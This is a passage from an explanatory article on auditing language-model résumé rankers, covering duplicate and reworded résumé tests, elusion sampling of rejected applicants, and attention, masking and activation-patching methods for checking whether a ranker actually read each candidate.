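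Replacement can also give a false alarm if the model already knows the candidate. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that methods of this kind give different scores depending on whether a fact appears only in the prompt or also in the model's training. In one example, a passage about a programming function supports the model's answer but gets a lower score because the model could have answered from memory. A model ranking famous papers or popular products might likewise keep one near the top because it recognises the name. This should matter less for ordinary applicants, whose résumés the model has probably never seen.

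### Identical and reworded résumés

In the third test, the tester replaces one résumé with a copy of another from far away in the input. A ranker that judges by content should put the two copies next to each other. Two positions drawn at random from a list of 200 are (200 + 1)/3 = 67 places apart on average. If the copies are about as far apart in the output as they were in the input, the ranker is probably falling back on the input order.

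In a tournament, different results for two copies of a résumé aren't necessarily a failure, because one copy may be eliminated in a strong group while the other advances from a weak one. A ranker may also detect that the résumés are the same and sensibly list the applicant once. Changing the name on one copy prevents that, but several earlier audits cited by Roy and colleagues found that the name can affect a résumé's ranking, so the test is worth running both with and without the name change. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how language-model rankers treat exact duplicates.

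Reworded copies make a harder test. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) built candidate profiles at set levels of competence and turned each into several résumés that differed in wording, structure, polish and the quality of the text extracted from the file. A program with fixed rules discarded any version that changed the evidence. Across six setups with open models, those better at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones weren't reliably more stable in their decisions on the same evidence. Using each model's own chat format helped several of them identify the stronger candidates but didn't remove the instability.

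The tests differ in which of the three failures they catch:

| Result | The model never read the text | It read the text, without effect | It used the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant misses the shortlist | caught | caught | caught only if the plant lacks the surface cue |
| A favourite keeps its place with neutral text | caught | caught | usually not, because the cue goes with the text |
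| Identical résumés land far apart | caught if it affects one copy | caught if it affects one copy | not caught |
| Reworded copies land far apart | caught if it affects one copy | caught if it affects one copy | caught if the cue is in the wording |

The tester still needs a log to tell whether the model never read a résumé or read it without effect, because none of these results can distinguish the two. To check whether the model is relying on the wrong feature, the tester can alternate two planted candidates with the same experience, one whose résumé repeats the words of the advertisement and one whose résumé avoids them.

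### Re-judging a sample of the rejects

Planted candidates show how the ranker would treat an invented candidate. To estimate how many suitable real candidates it missed, the tester can judge a random sample of the rejects again. Lawyers do this when a lawsuit requires them to search a company's files, often with a program that selects which documents they read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of relevant documents among those that nobody reviewed. A sample used to estimate this proportion is called an elusion sample.

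Suppose 5,000 applicants were rejected, and a second judge goes through a random 200 and finds no good candidate. If a share p of all the rejects were good, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)^200. Setting that to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%.

Up to about 75 of the 5,000 could still be good. If the ranker had shortlisted 50 good candidates, it might have found only 50 of 125, or 40%. If the second judge found one good candidate in the sample instead of none, the bound would rise to about 2.4%, or nearly 120 applicants.

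People in the legal field have had trouble with these numbers. A sample of about 2,400 (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02²) gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules* describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399", which became part of a rule for when to stop reading. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for mangling such statistics and suggests "a random sample of size 2,400" as more direct wording.

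In a million unread documents, a margin of two percentage points is 20,000 documents. Reviewers who found 10,000 relevant documents and missed another 20,000 would have found only a third of the total. The formula for the margin also assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. If a sample of 2,399 contains no relevant documents, the upper bound on the share that are relevant is about 0.12%, far tighter than the two-point margin.

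Elusion samples detect common mistakes well but often miss a single outstanding applicant. If the ranker rejected one person who belonged in the top five, a sample of 200 from 5,000 rejects would include that person 4% of the time. With only 195 rejects, the employer can have a model score each one separately instead of sampling.

The second judge also makes mistakes. If it recognises only a share s of the good candidates in the sample, the true upper bound is 1.5%/s. At s = 0.8, that is 1.9%, or about 93 applicants. The bound can rise much further if the second judge shares the first one's errors. Suppose the ranker rejected people who "ran a distribution centre" because their résumés don't include the word "warehouse". The same model, run again, might recognise only a tenth of them. The bound would then be about 15%, or more than 700 applicants, even though the judge again found no good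 candidates in the sample.

A second model from another company may still repeat the first one's mistakes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both preferred machine-written summaries. A better second judge also uses a different method, such as checking each requirement separately, and a person should judge at least part of the sample.

The tester can also hide some known good candidates in the sample. If the second judge recognises 16 of 20, s is about 0.8. But the hidden candidates have to resemble the ones the ranker tends to miss, or s will come out too high.

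Another approach estimates the number of missed candidates from the overlap between several searches. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they never caught. In its basic form, if exactly one search found n₁ of the good candidates and exactly two found n₂, the number missed by all of them is about n₁²/(2n₂). With 12 found once and 9 found twice, the estimate is 144/18 = 8 missed candidates. In simulated document reviews, stopping rules based on such estimates worked well. But the estimates depend on each good candidate having some chance of being found. If every search relies on the word "warehouse", none will find the good candidates who never use it, and the estimate will be too low.

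### Attention from the query to each candidate

With an open-weight model, the tester can also look inside. A language model contains many attention heads, small units that fetch information from earlier in the text. For each word it processes, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the words that the model can see. If the query comes after the candidates, the attention that candidate i receives from the query is

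mᵢ = (1/|Q|) Σ A(t, j),

where A(t, j) is the weight from word t to word j, and the sum runs over all words t in the query Q and all words j in the candidate's text.

In *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) used attention weights to rank documents without having the model write anything. They summed the weights over all heads, then repeated the calculation with "N/A" as the query and subtracted the result, because punctuation and other meaningless tokens attract attention whatever the query is. If one document receives 0.012 with the real query and 0.010 with "N/A", and another receives 0.009 and 0.004, the second ranks higher because the query raised its attention by 0.005, compared with 0.002 for the first.

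Averaged over all queries in eleven test sets, the attention method scored an nDCG of 60.4 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 52.0 when the same model wrote out its ranking by the RankGPT method. When each test set counted equally, the lead was only half a point. With Mistral 7B, the attention method scored 57.3 and RankGPT scored 44.0, close to BM25's 44.7. Mistral wrote a correctly formatted ranking for only 34% of queries. Its attention contained information about relevance that was missing from its written answers.

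Later work relies on far fewer heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) used 70 examples to pick out heads that attend to the relevant parts of a long text. Switching off these heads damaged the model's ability to find a hidden sentence more than switching off the heads that an earlier method had identified, so they seem to help find it. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) also penalised heads for attending to irrelevant documents, and found that the best heads were concentrated in the middle layers. The paper warns that results can depend on how the instructions are worded.

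*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selects 16 attention heads for its ranker, QRRanker. *Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) uses two of the 1,152 heads in a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy of the model writes its reasoning about the question and the candidates. A second copy then scores each candidate by the attention it receives from that reasoning instead of from the question. This method averaged an nDCG of 82.2 over nine test sets, compared with 79.1 for QRRanker and 70.3 for the first-stage order.

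So attention can be a good guide to relevance. In these rankers it also determines the result, because the program sorts the candidates by it. In an ordinary ranker the model writes the shortlist, and information that its attention picked up may never affect what it writes. In *Scalable In-context Ranking with Generative Models*, Gupta, You and colleagues (2025) trained a ranker called BlockRank to direct attention in one middle layer to the relevant document. In a version made to test the method, without the usual training on written answers, the attention identified the right document out of 50 for 28.6% of queries, while the model's written answer did so for 15.8%. With both kinds of training, the figures were 29.1% and 28.7%.

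High attention can also have other causes. *Attention Basin* (2025) reports that documents at the edges of a prompt receive more attention, so a résumé may score high because of its position. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) reports on three small rerankers in which heads appear to attend to separator tokens as a way of doing nothing. One of the three seemed to base its scores on signs that a document was irrelevant, and in such a model a document could attract attention because the model was rejecting it. Low attention is also ambiguous, because the formula for the weights never gives exactly zero and there is no threshold below which a candidate counts as unread.

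Researchers have argued for years over whether attention explains what a model does. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this by raising the attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't change in two small models, may have got slightly worse in a third, and showed mixed effects that cancelled out in a fourth. This is weak evidence about ranking because the models had at most 3 billion parameters, the extra attention went to function words, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only over short distances, while the null results were at longer ones.

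An auditor could still use attention to decide which rejects to judge again. A résumé that receives a lot of attention from the query but ends up in 150th place is more worth rechecking than one drawn at random. But the elusion estimate has to come from a separate random sample.

### Masking and activation patching

Masking is an alternative to replacing a favourite's text that works inside the model. The tester blocks the rest of the prompt from attending to one candidate's words and checks whether the shortlist changes. The prompt keeps its length and order, and there is no odd replacement text to affect the ranking.

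*Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) masked the passage in multiple-choice tests by blocking attention from the answer options to it. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 78% to 52% on a set of school reading questions, so the model had been using the passage. On a set of science questions, accuracy fell only from 96% to 90%. The model may have already known many of those answers. Some information from the passage could also have reached the answer options through the question, because attention from the question to the passage was not blocked. A tester who masks a résumé therefore has to block attention to it from every later part of the prompt, including the other résumés.

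Activation patching works in the opposite direction, by putting information back. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) used it to find out which parts of a ranker respond to the role that the prompt assigns. The same steps would work for a résumé:

1. Run the model on the real résumé and save its internal values.
2. Run it again on a neutral résumé of the same length.
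3. Repeat the second run, but copy in the saved values at one point in the network.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back toward the original one.

If L is the model's preference for Yes over No, the share recovered is

(L_patched − L_neutral) / (L_real − L_neutral).

With L at 2.0 for the real résumé, −1.0 for the neutral one and 1.4 after patching, the share is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8, so most of the difference between the two résumés passes through that point. Patching can help a developer find where in a model information about a candidate is lost, even though the candidate's text was in the prompt. But it takes many runs per candidate, and Vast and colleagues avoided it in their main experiments because it scales poorly.

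According to *Weight Patching* (2026), the result can also change with how the tester alters the input and which output they measure. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites advice from Heimersheim and Nanda to treat patching as evidence that a component contributes under particular conditions, not as a full account of how the model works.

Even a clear patching result may not identify the criterion a model used. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) used patching on a web agent that tried to click on things that weren't on the page. The list of the agent's possible actions mattered most, and restoring its internal values at one layer recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of the agent's original choice. But the patching couldn't show which property of the list led to that choice. Similarly, patching could show that a résumé's text raised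 its score without showing whether the reason was six years of running a distribution centre or the word "warehouse" among the hobbies. An employer can test that by editing each in turn, without access to the model's internals.
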